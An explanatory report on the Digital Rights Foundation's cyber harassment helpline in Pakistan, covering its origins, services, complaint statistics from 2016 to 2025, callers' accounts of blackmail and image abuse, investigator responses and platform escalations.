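# The Digital Rights Foundation's Cyber Harassment Helpline in Pakistan and its annual reports

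## How the helpline began and what it does for a caller

The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) is a women-led non-profit organisation in Pakistan that works on privacy, free expression and safety online. Since 1 December 2016 it has run a free, confidential helpline for people who face online harassment, blackmail, impersonation, hacking or fraud. The service was called the Cyber Harassment Helpline until April 2025, when DRF renamed it the Digital Security Helpline. Staff answer calls to a toll-free number (0800-39393), emails and social media messages. They advise on digital security and the law, and offer basic counselling. They cannot investigate harassers or delete posts themselves, and depend on Pakistan's cybercrime investigators and the platform companies to do so.

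*Digital Security Helpline Annual Report* (Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit, 2026) records 23,032 cases up to the end of 2025, with women in the majority throughout. That figure comes from DRF itself, as do nearly all published numbers about the helpline.

### Why DRF opened it

The idea for the helpline came from training sessions that the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) ran at universities. The programme, Hamara Internet ("Our Internet"), taught young women what online harassment is, how to protect their accounts and how to report abuse. It reached 1,800 of them, according to *Cyber Harassment Helpline*, DRF's report on the service's first four months. Nighat Dad, the lawyer who founded DRF, told Dawn (2016) that students then began phoning and messaging with problems of their own. Some had nobody in the family to tell. Many were also wary of the authorities. DRF told IFEX, a network of free-expression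 organisations, that some women feared investigators would not take them seriously, and that others had gone to investigators and been shamed or blamed.

Qandeel Baloch, who had become famous through social media, was murdered in July 2016. Basit, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) write in *Cyber Harassment Helpline Report 2023* that people who supported her received similar threats, and that DRF concluded women online needed more reliable help than an occasional workshop.

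Parliament passed the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA), Pakistan's cybercrime law, in the same year. The Act made online harassment a punishable offence, and the government made the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) responsible for enforcing it. Helpline callers could now report a specific offence to a specific agency, and Basit and colleagues credit the Act with making concrete legal advice possible. According to Jawad (2026), in *DRF Annual Report 2025*, the complaints that reach DRF's lawyers fall mainly under sections 20, 21 and 24, which broadly cover attacks on a person's reputation, sexual images and online stalking.

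DRF guides callers through the Act but also criticises it. In *Protection of human rights defenders in the digital age* (2026), a submission to the UN human rights office, DRF objects that authorities have used vague provisions to restrict criticism of the government and the armed forces. One such provision is Section 20. Jawad summarises DRF research on its use against journalists, but the same section may also help a woman whose former partner is spreading lies about her.

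DRF presented the helpline at a conference in Islamabad on 28 November 2016 and began taking calls three days later. It promised legal advice, digital security support, psychological counselling and a referral system, according to The Express Tribune's *Nation's first cyber harassment helpline to be launched soon* (2016). The support staff were all women and included a psychologist, a digital security expert and a lawyer. DRF thanks the Urgent Action Fund for helping to start the service, and a press release carried by The Truth International also names the Netherlands, which had given Dad its Human Rights Tulip award, as a funder. The helpline received almost 100 calls in the first month and 160 in the second, which was more than DRF had planned for, so it quickly hired more staff.

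### From first contact to advice

Most people contact the helpline by phone. In 2025 it recorded 3,012 new cases, counting only the first contact about each problem. Of these, 2,696 (90%) came by phone, 171 through social media, 143 by email and two in person. The phone's share in 2023 was 89% (both percentages are calculated from DRF's counts). Sarwar and colleagues value the phone because staff can build trust in a live conversation. The written channels serve people who live abroad or have no private place to talk. In the early months, staff discouraged people who wrote on Facebook from sharing personal details there and moved them to a safer channel.

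The helpline is probably open seven days a week, but sources disagree. DRF started with Monday to Friday, 9 am to 5 pm, and told IFEX not long afterwards that it had expanded to seven days. However, DRF's web page *Cyber Harassment Helpline*, with a privacy policy last modified in December 2018, lists five. DRF advertised seven days in its report for 2023, in *Over 20,000 cases of Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence (TFGBV)* (2025) and in its newsletter *November 2025* (2025), but Sarwar and colleagues gave five in March 2026. The latest listing, Monday to Sunday, 9 am to 5 pm, is in the website footer on the page for DRF's *Policy Brief Cyber Harassment Helpline* (2019), which bears a second date of July 2026. The footer gives these as "office" hours and doesn't expressly say they apply to the phone line. Every version gives hours of 9 am to 5 pm, with no cover at night.

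Callers need not give their names. Basit and colleagues explain that staff generally do not ask for identifying details, but do ask for the caller's city and region, age and gender, the platform involved and any relationship with the harasser. They ask for the city because it determines which investigators' office the caller would have to visit, and about the relationship because a former husband can intimidate a caller in different ways than a stranger can. DRF also uses the answers in its research and advocacy.

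DRF told IFEX that it does not record calls or use an answering machine, and that it takes calls in soundproof rooms, apart from its main office, that only helpline staff may enter. Before the launch, Shmyla Khan, the lawyer then in charge of the project, told Dawn that the helpline would not store any data. It later allowed some storage, which seems hard to avoid, since a lawyer cannot pursue a case for an unknown client. Under the 2018 policy, staff may hold personal information on an unresolved case if the caller consents, and must delete it once the case is resolved. By 2023 this information could include a name, contact details and photographs kept as evidence. DRF promised to keep them only while its lawyer was following the case, and to show them to nobody outside the helpline team.

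Staff also do not call back without the caller's explicit permission. This protects women whose relatives might answer the phone, but it means DRF often never learns how a case ended.

Callers mostly get legal and technical advice. Sarwar and colleagues' chart of services for 2025, read in the order of its labels, shows legal guidance alone in 1,233 cases, legal guidance with digital security support in 1,277, digital security support alone in 324 and general help in 159. Legal guidance was therefore part of 84% of new cases (calculated). Counselling, alone or with another service, was recorded in only 19. Staff probably comfort callers far more often than they log, since those who answered DRF's small feedback survey mostly reported feeling emotionally supported. Still, 19 cases in a year is very few for a service that has advertised psychological counselling since its launch. The phrase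 "basic psycho-social support", used by Better Internet for Kids, a European online-safety site that profiles DRF, is more modest and fits these figures better.

Legal guidance means explaining which offence the abuse might amount to, what evidence to keep and how to file a complaint. Some callers need more help, and in 2025 DRF's lawyers assisted 68 people, took 143 calls and made 30 visits to courts and investigators' offices. They help people file complaints in person in Lahore, Karachi and Islamabad; two years earlier, they offered this only in Lahore. For callers elsewhere, DRF maintains Ab Aur Nahin (roughly "no more" in Urdu), an online directory of lawyers around the country who take such cases for free.

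Staff help people recover hacked accounts, get fake profiles removed and protect their devices against phishing or surveillance. They also advise on AI-made images. Baloch (2026), in *Digital Threats Against At-Risk Communities in Pakistan*, found from the helpline's logs that staff recommend a narrow range of tools. In 46 cases logged as purely digital security matters in 2024, they recommended Malwarebytes, a program that finds and removes malicious software, 45 times. In 51 such cases in 2025, they recommended it 30 times, and a password manager and a browser add-on for encrypted connections twice each. A malware scan makes sense for someone who fears that a device is compromised, but it does much less for someone who has given a fraudster a password or login code. The annual report's chart shows 324 cases for 2025 rather than 51, presumably because the two counts use different definitions,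 which DRF does not explain.

### Referral, escalation and the change of investigator

Advice alone often does not stop the abuse. When it does not, staff can refer the caller to another body, escalate the case to a platform, or do both.

When staff refer a caller, they recommend a body that could act, usually the cybercrime investigators, and explain what it will expect to see. The caller decides whether to go, and many have reasons not to, so the number of referrals doesn't show how many complaints were filed. Some referrals are to services that don't deal with cybercrime. An early account of the helpline by the MIT Center for Civic Media mentions other helplines for domestic violence and emotional trauma.

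When the helpline escalates a case, its staff take action themselves. Several large platforms have given DRF "trusted partner" status, which lets staff write directly to the company's employees and ask them to take down content or restore an account. Sarwar and colleagues describe this as a step for cases where the platform's ordinary reporting tools are missing or have failed. Where DRF has no such channel, as with many small websites that host intimate images, staff find their own way to get the material removed.

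The investigators who receive the helpline's referrals have changed. In 2017 the FIA had cybercrime centres in six cities, and complainants had to go to one in person to start proceedings. In 2018 the FIA announced an expansion to 15 cities. A 2023 amendment to PECA let the ordinary police take notice of cybercrimes and pass them to the FIA. According to Jawad's chronology, further PECA amendments passed on 29 January 2025, and the government formally established the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA) as an independent institution on 22 April. The NCCIA also has offices in 15 cities.

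Sarwar and colleagues urge policymakers to put money and training into existing agencies instead of "repeatedly establishing and dissolving new investigative bodies". In the same publication, Dad calls 2025 a turbulent year for cybercrime enforcement, which left both victims and officers unsure of the rules. Further change may follow, since the government of Sindh province proposed its own cybercrime unit on 7 December 2025. In March 2026, Sarwar and colleagues still described provincial units as a possibility and asked for clear rules on who would handle what. DRF's 2025 case studies can mislead about which agency was involved, because they name the NCCIA even for a journalist's complaint about fake accounts that appeared in 2021, when the FIA still did this work.

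### The new name and the Emerging Threats Lab

DRF announced the name Digital Security Helpline on 24 April 2025, two days after the NCCIA's formal establishment, and held a relaunch event on 25 November. It says the work had outgrown the old name. The helpline began with technology-facilitated gender-based violence (TFGBV), which is abuse through digital tools that targets people because of their gender. It now also handles attacks against journalists, human rights defenders and civil society groups, and Baloch presents the relaunch as recognition of that wider mandate. DRF also wants to serve people across South Asia and beyond. The original service continues, and Digital Rights Foundation's newsletter *October 2026* (2026) still describes a helpline that responds to online harm with legal and emotional assistance.

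The main addition is the Emerging Threats Lab, which DRF presents as the first of its kind in South Asia. It is meant to monitor and analyse new forms of digital attack, especially sophisticated ones against organisations and activists, and to help respond to them. DRF uses the name inconsistently, sometimes writing "Emerging Threat Lab" and elsewhere reintroducing the whole helpline as the "Digital Security Threat Lab". In March 2026 Dad described the lab as under steady development, and the helpline's annual report for 2025 lists no separate caseload for it. For now, the lab is better understood as a project still being built than as a second service with results to assess.

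### The strain on staff

DRF learned early that staff needed time to recover after hard calls, and they still do. For the 2023 report, Basit and colleagues interviewed an associate who had worked on the helpline for three years. The associate described absorbing callers' emotions and missing calls because of slow internet and faulty phone lines. The associate also explained that the helpline cannot keep anyone on duty for long stretches, so few people are available at a time and the pressure on them grows. Colleagues and wellbeing sessions had helped, the associate said.

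Two years later DRF asked an analyst with about five years' experience to rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). She gave a 5 to feeling emotionally affected by difficult cases, but only a 2 to finding moments of recovery after them. She gave 4s to coping during calls, work-life balance and support from DRF. She was one employee answering her own employer, so her ratings cannot show how the whole team is faring. The low score for recovery fits what the associate had described in 2023, and Sarwar and colleagues suggest more breaks.

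## What the complaint counts show, 2016 to 2025

### New cases by year

The helpline had its busiest year in 2021, with 4,441 new cases. In 2025 it had 3,012, about a third fewer.

| Year | New cases | Change on previous year (calculated) | Longer opening hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 904 | – | Seven days a week from August |
| 2018 | 1,283 | +42% | – |
| 2019 | 1,755 | +37% | – |
| 2020 | 3,298 | +88% | Round the clock, June to September |
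| 2021 | 4,441 | +35% | Seven days a week, May to September |
| 2022 | 2,695 | −39% | Seven days a week from May |
| 2023 | 2,473 | −8% | – |
| 2024 | 3,171 | +28% | – |
| 2025 | 3,012 | −5% | – |

The totals for 2017 to 2020 are sums of the monthly figures in a chart by Basit (2021), part of DRF's five-year report. All nine years add up to 23,032, which matches DRF's cumulative total, so the series leaves out December 2016, the launch month. Digital Rights Foundation's *Cyber Harassment Helpline Completes Its Four Months of Operation* reports 406 individual cases up to March 2017, and the chart shows 287 for January to March, so December probably had about 120 cases.

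The early totals are less reliable than the later ones. Digital Rights Foundation's *The Cyber Harassment Helpline Completes One Year of its Operations* reports 1,551 complaints from December 2016 to November 2017, far more than the chart's 904 for 2017. Repeat calls probably explain much of the gap, since the 406 cases in the first four months had produced 535 calls. For 2019, The News International's *DRF helpline releases annual stats* gives 2,023 cases and an average of 146 calls a month, or about 1,752 calls for the year. That is almost the same as the chart's 1,755, so the chart may omit people who contacted the helpline in writing that year. If so, part of the 88% jump in 2020 comes from a change in counting. The News International later put the jump at 70%, which fits neither figure for 2019. Cases clearly rose steeply in 2020, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

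Publicity and longer hours probably explain much of the peak. DRF kept the phones open day and night from June to September 2020, during the pandemic, and it received 57% of the year's cases in those four months (calculated). The busiest month on record is July 2021, with 714 cases. The media were then covering two incidents of violence against women, and social media users shared the helpline's number widely. DRF opened at weekends to cope with demand, which brought in still more callers. Basit could not say whether abuse had increased or more people had decided to seek help.

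The gender figures support the publicity explanation. Between 2021 and 2025, cases affecting women fell from 3,045 to 1,709, while cases affecting men fell only slightly, from 1,322 to 1,279. Almost all of the decline since the peak was therefore among women, the group most likely to have responded to those posts.

### The rise that came from comparing eight months with twelve

In May 2026 DRF published Baloch's study of digital threats, which covers May 2024 to December 2025. Baloch counts 5,041 new cases in that period, 2,029 in the last eight months of 2024 and 3,012 in 2025. ProPakistani's *Pakistan’s Online Harassment Problem Is Getting Worse* compared the two numbers as if both covered full years and reported an increase of nearly a thousand cases.

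Baloch does not claim such an increase. The full-year figure for 2024 is 3,171, so cases fell slightly in 2025. The monthly average was also almost flat, at 254 for the last eight months of 2024 and 251 for 2025 (calculated). DRF's monthly chart suggests that there were more cases from May to December in 2025 than in the same months of 2024, perhaps by a tenth, but low counts in early 2025 more than offset this.

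Digital Rights Foundation's *Inside Pakistan's Digital Abuse Crisis* (2026), part of DRF's publicity, describes the 20-month period as 18 months, which did not help readers spot the problem. Dawn avoided the mistake by printing only the combined total. Its earlier story on the 2025 annual report described a "sharp rise in cyber harassment cases", although cases in DRF's cyber harassment category had fallen from 2,741 to 2,586. The same story correctly stressed a rise in cases involving children.

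### What people complained about

Financial fraud was the most common complaint in 2025. The table gives the largest categories in DRF's charts, plus impersonation. "Social engineering" means tricking people into handing over information or access.

| Complaint, 2025 | All cases | Women and trans women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud | 672 | 203 | 469 |
| Hacking | 600 | 317 | 281 |
| Social engineering | 414 | 221 | 192 |
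| Threats | 402 | 343 | 54 |
| Image-based abuse (IBA) | 361 | 295 | 60 |
| Sextortion | 293 | 260 | 33 |
| Information requests | 252 | not given | not given |
| Blackmail | 221 | 194 | 26 |
| Defamation | 211 | 160 | 57 |
| Non-consensual intimate images (NCII) | 150 | 129 | 20 |
| Unsolicited contact | 150 | 109 | 40 |
| Fake profiles | 117 | 90 | 25 |
| Impersonation | 75 | not given | not given |

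The columns for women and men do not always add up to the total, and for defamation they exceed it by six, but these discrepancies are small and the pattern is still fairly clear. Men mostly report losing money or accounts, while women report most of the threats, image abuse and sextortion.

The rows overlap because staff can give one case several labels. If someone breaks into a woman's account, finds her photographs and demands money, the case could be counted under hacking, IBA and sextortion. The labels in the 2025 charts add up to 4,555, or about one and a half per case (calculated). In 2023, Basit and colleagues found that 48% of the cases women reported about misuse of their images involved blackmail.

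Labels also change from year to year, which can make comparisons misleading. In 2023 the helpline recorded 460 cases of blackmail, a label that then included demands for money or sex from people threatening to spread intimate images. By 2025 sextortion had its own label, and the helpline recorded 293 cases of it and 221 of blackmail. Together these make 514, although the number of separate cases may be lower because some could carry both labels.

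Baloch reports 500 blackmail and 282 sextortion complaints from women and trans women over the 20 months. Subtracting the 2025 figures leaves 306 for blackmail and only 22 for sextortion in the last eight months of 2024, so staff seem to have rarely used the sextortion label before 2025. Complaints under the two labels combined fell only slightly, from an average of 41 a month in late 2024 to 38 a month in 2025 (calculated).

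The image abuse counts have a similar problem. In the 2023 report, NCUI meant non-consensual use of *information*, which could include a phone number. Baloch uses NCUI for non-consensual use of *images*, and the 2025 annual report uses IBA instead. The 334 NCUI cases in 2023 and the 361 IBA cases in 2025 therefore don't show a reliable trend.

The growth in complaints about account attacks is more likely to reflect a real increase. Hacking complaints rose from 286 in 2023 to 600 in 2025, and social engineering complaints from 59 to 414. Staff may have become more willing to label complaints as social engineering, but Sarwar and colleagues also describe activists and journalists losing their WhatsApp accounts to fraudsters, who then asked the victims' contacts for money. The helpline had already received 855 complaints about WhatsApp hacking or phishing in 2019.

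### Why an ordinary photograph can count as abuse

DRF counts IBA separately from NCII because a picture without nudity can still do serious harm in Pakistan. People may judge a woman's honour, and her family's, by where her photograph appears and what seems to be happening in it. Sarwar and colleagues explain that abusers add suggestive captions, emojis or music to everyday pictures. In one 2025 case, a man in Lahore posted his former partner's pictures on TikTok with inappropriate songs and defamatory captions.

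A count of nude and sexual images alone would miss cases involving ordinary photographs. The wider category includes them, but it puts very different harms under one label, and DRF does not publish how many of the 361 cases involved ordinary photographs. That number also cannot be fairly compared with figures from countries that count only intimate images.

### Predatory loan apps

Lenders behind loan apps also used image abuse to collect debts. In 2023 callers told the helpline that these apps had accessed their contact lists and photo galleries. The lenders then threatened borrowers' friends and relatives, used the pictures for blackmail, and in some cases edited them into intimate images.

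Complaints dropped sharply after the FIA took notice of the apps in July 2023, according to Basit and colleagues. Sarwar and colleagues also credit the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, the telecoms regulator, but call the decline temporary because the helpline was again receiving reports of similar apps in 2025. The size of either wave is unknown because DRF has no complaint label for loan apps. Its 2023 platform chart lists only seven cases under "loan app", which is probably far too low, since much of the harassment would have reached people through calls and messages.

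### Who contacts the helpline

Women accounted for 57% of new cases in 2025 and men for 42% (calculated). DRF reports 58% for women, which is slightly higher than the share calculated from its counts, even when the 22 trans women are included. One trans man and one non-binary person also sought help. Few callers are trans, but the abuse they report can be distinctive. Trans women made 18 of the 27 hate speech complaints in 2023, a year when organised online campaigns targeted them.

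In 491 cases in 2025, someone else called the helpline for the person affected. Basit (2023) found that relatives made 57% of such calls in 2022 and friends 20%, even though many women wanted above all to keep their families from finding out.

Former husbands and partners were the harassers in 253 cases in 2025, up from 218 the year before. The 2023 figure was 209 (calculated from two categories), but that year's report has no information on the relationship for 1,790 of its 2,473 cases. Better record-keeping could therefore explain some of the increase since then.

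About half of the people in the 2025 cases were aged 18 to 30. Young adults may face more abuse, but they may also be more likely to ask for help. In earlier DRF research, 81% of respondents who knew that Pakistan had laws against cybercrime were between 18 and 25.

Cases involving minors fell from at least 184 in 2021 to 99 in 2022 and 81 in 2023, then rose to 124 in 2024 and 159 in 2025. Although there were fewer such cases in 2025 than in 2021, they made up a larger share of all cases. The 2025 cases involved 115 girls and 44 boys, and the youngest child was six. DRF's school visits may have contributed to the recent rise by bringing in younger callers. In 2025 its staff spoke to 2,857 students at 16 government schools in Lahore.

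Sarwar and colleagues' 2025 count for journalists and media workers is 94, down from 121 in Digital Rights Foundation's release for 2024. They nevertheless report a "significant increase" in cases from journalists facing censorship, threats and other attacks in 2025. Particular kinds of attack may have become more common even though the total fell.

Punjab, the most populous province, accounted for 69.5% of cases in 2025. Lahore, where DRF is based, had 846 cases, more than Sindh, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Balochistan and Islamabad combined. In 2023, nobody in Gilgit-Baltistan, a remote northern region, contacted the helpline. Basit and colleagues suggested that the helpline's uneven reach or poor awareness of how to report could be the reason, and warned against concluding that no abuse happened there. Eight cases came from the region in 2025, the year DRF held a session at a girls' college there.

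WhatsApp was the platform in 34% of the 2025 cases. In the helpline's first year, Facebook was the most common platform, with 45% of callers. The move to private messaging makes abuse harder to prove, because WhatsApp's "View Once" pictures disappear after the recipient opens them, which can erase the evidence of a threat.

### Why the counts cannot measure how common abuse is

The helpline records everyone who contacts it with a new problem, so its totals include cases that are not gender-based violence. In 2023 alone it recorded 151 general inquiries and 742 fraud complaints, 506 of them from men, although Basit and colleagues wrote that fraud was outside its remit. DRF has still sometimes described its whole caseload as technology-facilitated gender-based violence. The headline of its April 2025 press release used the term for more than 20,000 cases, meaning all 20,020 that the helpline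 had recorded by the end of 2024, and Dawn used it for the 3,171 cases of 2024.

Using DRF's narrower "cyber harassment" category would not solve this. In 2025 that category included 2,586 of the 3,012 cases. Only 365 were general inquiries or "other digital issues". Even if all of those concerned fraud, at least 307 of the 672 fraud complaints must have been recorded elsewhere, most likely under cyber harassment. DRF has not published a total for gender-based cases alone, and the overlapping labels make it impossible to calculate one.

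Even a cleaner total would describe only the people who found the helpline and chose to use it. In 2025, 75% of callers had first heard of it through social media, and another 15% came from other helplines, including those of the police. Women are also less likely to have a mobile phone to call from. Sarwar and colleagues cite figures from GSMA, the mobile industry's association, showing that 58% of women in Pakistan own one, compared with 93% of men. Assuming equal numbers of women and men in the country, women who own phones contact the helpline at about twice the rate of men who do (calculated). Women may face more abuse, or they may be more likely to know about the helpline and trust it.

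In DRF's report for 2021, Basit cautioned against treating callers as typical of the country, noting that earlier research had found more men than women reporting online harassment, the opposite of the helpline's pattern. The worst abuse may be especially hard to count, as Baloch describes an "evidence paradox" in which severe harassment drives people offline or into private channels and so leaves little public trace.

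Two DRF surveys of women give some idea of the abuse that is never reported to the helpline. In *Measuring Pakistani Women's Experiences of Online Violence* (2017), 70% of respondents feared that pictures they posted online would be misused, and 40% had experienced stalking and harassment on messaging apps. For *Fostering Open Spaces in Pakistan* (2019), DRF surveyed women working in media and information. Of these, 55% reported online abuse or harassment, but only 14.2% had sought help. Basit quotes both surveys without saying how many women took part, and women in the media are not typical of the population, so neither survey gives a national rate. They do show how much the helpline's numbers could depend on willingness to report. If the share of women seeking help rose from one in seven to two in seven, the number contacting the helpline could double without any increase in abuse.

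## What happens after a complaint: investigators, platforms and callers' accounts

### Referrals to investigators

In 2023 helpline staff referred 1,278 of 2,224 cyber harassment cases (57.5%) to the FIA because they thought legal action would serve those callers best in the long run. In 2025 they referred 79% of 2,586 cases, or about 2,040 (calculated), to the NCCIA. DRF does not explain the rise. Callers may have brought more serious cases, or staff may have become quicker to recommend a formal complaint. DRF also does not publish how many callers took the advice.

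Many people have good reasons not to complain to the NCCIA. They can start a complaint on its online portal, but Sarwar and colleagues write that this often gets no response. When officers do respond, they ask the complainant to come in and verify the complaint in person, and the agency has offices in only 15 cities. A woman who needs her family's permission or money to travel may have to tell them about the abuse. Some women fear that relatives would then take away their phones, confine them to the house or attack them in the name of honour. These fears also stop women who live close to an office from complaining.

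Basit and colleagues interviewed an FIA assistant sub-inspector with almost 30 years' experience, to whom DRF regularly refers cases. He estimated that only 10 to 15% of women pursue legal action, and said most want the matter settled discreetly, away from police stations and courts. He said the FIA's centre in Multan served 14 districts and some victims had to travel up to 400 km to reach the agency. He wanted an office in every district. His estimate is one officer's impression and seems to refer to women already in contact with the FIA, so the share among everyone the helpline refers could be lower.

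DRF's lawyers can accompany only a few callers through this process. The 68 people they assisted in 2025 amount to about 3% of that year's referrals (calculated). They assisted fewer people in 2023 (43) but made more visits to courts and investigators (77, compared with 30 in 2025). The newspaper Dawn mistakenly reported the legal team's 143 calls in 2025 as 143 cases.

### How many callers live near an office

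DRF's published percentages suggest that access to an office changed wildly from year to year. Its city tables suggest that it hardly changed.

| Year | Share from cities with an office, as published | Share in DRF's city table (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 67.6% of referred cases | 65% of harassment cases |
| 2024 | 36% of harassment cases | – |
| 2025 | 51% of harassment cases | 64% of all new cases |

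The 2024 figure of 36% must be wrong as stated, because the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) press release gives it as 619 of 2,741 cases, which is 23%. But 619 is 36% of about 1,720, a plausible number of referrals for that year. DRF may have meant that 36% of *referred* cases came from cities *without* an office, compared with about 30% in 2023.

The 51% for 2025 may also come from mixing percentages of referred cases with percentages of all harassment cases. If 64.5% of referred cases came from cities with an office, and staff referred 79% of harassment cases, then referred cases from those cities would make up 51% of all harassment cases. DRF has not confirmed either explanation. The city tables are safer to rely on. They show 596 cases (27%) from cities without an office in 2023 and 892 (30%) in 2025.

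### Four callers' accounts

Sarwar and colleagues publish four callers' accounts in the report for 2025. One woman met a man through a Facebook group. He asked for pictures, swearing on his mother that he would delete them, and then threatened to misuse them unless she gave him her phone number. He also claimed to run an orphanage and asked her to act as mother to one of the children. For five months she sent pictures, along with money for toys and the child's upkeep. After an argument, she told him to stop writing. He then sent all the pictures back to her and demanded 30,000 Pakistani rupees (PKR) not to upload them.

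She paid, and he asked for more. When she refused, he posted the pictures from a fake account in her name, and took them down only after another payment. Then he demanded PKR 100,000, which she did not have, and posted them again. Relatives and neighbours accused her of uploading them herself. Her sisters-in-law suggested that her husband divorce her. He stayed silent but did not leave, which she later saw as support.

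A friend told her about the helpline, whose staff explained how to document the evidence and approach the NCCIA. She said officers there did not take the case seriously at first and told her to wait 15 days, then another 15 for a follow-up. She waited whole days at the office only to hear that officers were on leave, and people there told her they had been coming for two years. Her friend's brother, a lawyer, pressed the agency to act, then contacted the blackmailer directly and threatened legal consequences. The blackmailer deleted the pictures but kept threatening her and her family. Her case was still open when DRF published the account.

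The second account comes from a journalist. In 2021 someone set up fake social media accounts with her name and photographs, and she filed a complaint, presumably with the FIA, although she names the NCCIA. Investigators closed the case after nearly a year because they could not trace the IP addresses. They never identified the culprits, and the fake content stayed online. She then went to DRF, which helped her report the accounts and get content removed. Her photographs resurfaced in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and each time she went back to DRF. She now avoids searching for her own pictures for fear of what she might find.

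In the other two cases investigators did more. The NCCIA registered a case against the Lahore man who had posted his former partner's pictures on TikTok, but he kept posting from other accounts for some time. A Pakistani woman living in Britain complained about threats from a man she had lent money to during an online relationship. The NCCIA summoned him, seized his phone for forensic analysis and froze his bank account. She still received threats, and said the agency told her little about its progress.

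DRF chose these four cases and published no reply from the investigators, so the cases cannot show how often complaints fail. None had led to a conviction, but some complaints do succeed. The FIA officer remembered a doctor, referred by DRF, whose harasser was a powerful man. The officer said the agency took up her case and she was now living happily.

Reporting from outside DRF supports the complaints about how officers treat women. For *Unsafe online, unheard otherwise*, Ahmad (2026) spoke to three women in Faisalabad, a city with an NCCIA office. One said an officer mocked her complaint and demanded her phone for forensic analysis. A teacher withdrew her complaint after a similar demand. The third, a freelance journalist, said an officer suggested that her harasser might just be an angry boyfriend. The NCCIA did not answer Ahmad's questions.

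The rules give officers 15 days to verify a complaint, normally 45 for an inquiry, and 60 to report once they have registered a case. DRF told Ahmad that officers have no power to take a complainant's phone at the verification stage. Demands for phones could especially discourage many of the helpline's callers, since a woman blackmailed over private pictures may drop her complaint rather than hand over the phone that holds them.

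### Complaints and convictions nationwide

Cybercrime complaints of any kind rarely lead to a conviction, according to official figures. ProPakistani's *Pakistan’s Cybercrime Conviction Rate Stayed Below 0.04% Despite 523,000 Complaints* (2026) takes the figures from a document presented in the National Assembly.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 134,710 | 161,828 | 157,465 |
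| Inquiries | 18,012 | 24,012 | 30,214 |
| Cases registered | 1,375 | 1,667 | 2,256 |
| Convictions | 92 | 60 | 39 |
| Acquittals | 416 | 268 | 168 |

In the last nine months of 2025, the NCCIA closed most complaints without an inquiry (73,332 of 94,592), according to data that Ahmad cites from a right-to-information request. Convictions fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, even though investigators registered more cases. The courts were deciding fewer cases overall. Acquittals fell just as steeply as convictions, which stayed at 18 to 19% of verdicts each year (calculated).

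There was little sign of improvement in 2026. Gishkori (2026), in *When the scammer gets away*, reports about 132,000 complaints by late November, with 217 cases sent to court and 14 people convicted. Gishkori cautions that yearly figures do not track the same complaints from stage to stage. ProPakistani's rate, which divides convictions by complaints, therefore doesn't measure a complainant's odds of success.

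The totals are uncertain. UN Pakistan's *Pakistan’s National Strategy to Counter Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* gives 135,000 complaints for 2024, while Ahmad found 171,600 on the NCCIA's website. The gap is even larger for 2025. According to the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Special Committee on Gender Mainstreaming meets* (2025), the head of the NCCIA told the committee in December that the agency had received 22,500 complaints that year, registered 620 cases and secured 26 convictions. The hearing was about digital violence against women, so he may have been counting only complaints of that kind, but the official summary doesn't include that qualification.

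He blamed a lack of money, prosecutors and investigators, and said each officer was handling about 565 complaints. Committee members replied that the agency had left even their own complaints unattended. Nukta, a news site, reported that only 33 female officers nationwide were assigned to gender-based cybercrime.

The NCCIA has been more upbeat in public. In a review of 2025 carried by The News, its spokesman described "unprecedented success", with 2,902 arrests and 774 "successful prosecutions". Those prosecutions can't all have ended in conviction if there were only 39 convictions. He may have meant cases brought to court, since Ahmad's data show 651 of these in nine months.

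Pakistan Press Foundation's *NCCIA receives over 10,000 cybercrime complaints in 53 days* reports 10,386 complaints, 442 registered cases and 1,749 arrests, based on the agency's figures from November 2026. It gives no number for convictions. Raids on illegal call centres accounted for 973 of the arrests, so much of this work probably concerned fraud, not harassment.

None of these sources reports helpline cases separately. As a rough illustration, if everyone referred in 2025 had filed a complaint and fared like the average complainant, investigators would have registered about 29 cases (calculated). Callers with well-kept evidence may do better than average. The national totals also include fraud complaints, which may lead to registered cases more often than harassment complaints do.

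### What DRF asks of investigators

DRF wants the NCCIA to verify identities online, set deadlines for replying to complainants and let them track their cases. Complainants have told the helpline that they travelled to another city for an appointment and found the officer absent. DRF also asks for a specialist harassment unit, more female officers, psychological support and offices that disabled people can enter. It says children should be able to report abuse with any trusted adult, such as a teacher or cousin. It also wants each police department in cities without an NCCIA office to name an officer who can handle cybercrime complaints.

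Most of these requests also appeared in the report for 2023, when DRF addressed them to the FIA. In that report, Basit and colleagues also asked the agency to publish complaints and cases by gender and by section of PECA, which would show how harassment complaints fare separately from fraud complaints. That request seems especially useful for judging the system, but it is missing from the 2025 list.

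The NCCIA has since tried hearing complaints by video to spare people the journey. In October 2026 its new head, Syed Ali Nasir Rizvi, heard complaints from around the country this way and told officers to prioritise cases of harassment against women, according to Pakistan Press Foundation's *NCCIA DG holds online court to address cybercrime, emphasises protection for women*. The hearing gave some people direct access to the agency's leadership, but it does not replace a portal that can verify every complainant remotely.

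### Escalations to platforms

The helpline made 177 escalations in 2023 and 221 in 2025, about seven for every 100 new cases in both years (calculated). Meta's platforms received 124 of the escalations in 2023 and 133 in 2025.

Platforms seem to be resolving a larger share of the cases DRF escalates to them. They resolved about half in 2023, as calculated from DRF's charts. In 2025, Facebook resolved 51 of 60 and Instagram 43 of 52, if the chart's figures follow the order of its labels. That reading fits DRF's total for Meta. The comparison between years is loose because DRF added a "partially resolved" category and staff choose which cases to escalate. TikTok resolved most escalations in both years, including 78% of 18 in 2023.

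Response times in 2025 varied a good deal:

| Platform | Average (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| TikTok | 1.6 | 1 |
| X | 2 | 2 |
| YouTube | 2.4 | 3 |
| Facebook | 5.4 | 3 |
| Instagram | 6.1 | 3 |

The averages for Facebook and Instagram are about twice the medians, which suggests that a few very slow cases raised them. Sarwar and colleagues report that some cases across the platforms took 28 to 90 days or longer, which is enough time for a blackmailer to do a great deal of damage. WhatsApp was the fastest, but it apparently received only four escalations, even though about 1,000 new cases involved it. Abuse in private messages often leaves no public post to remove.

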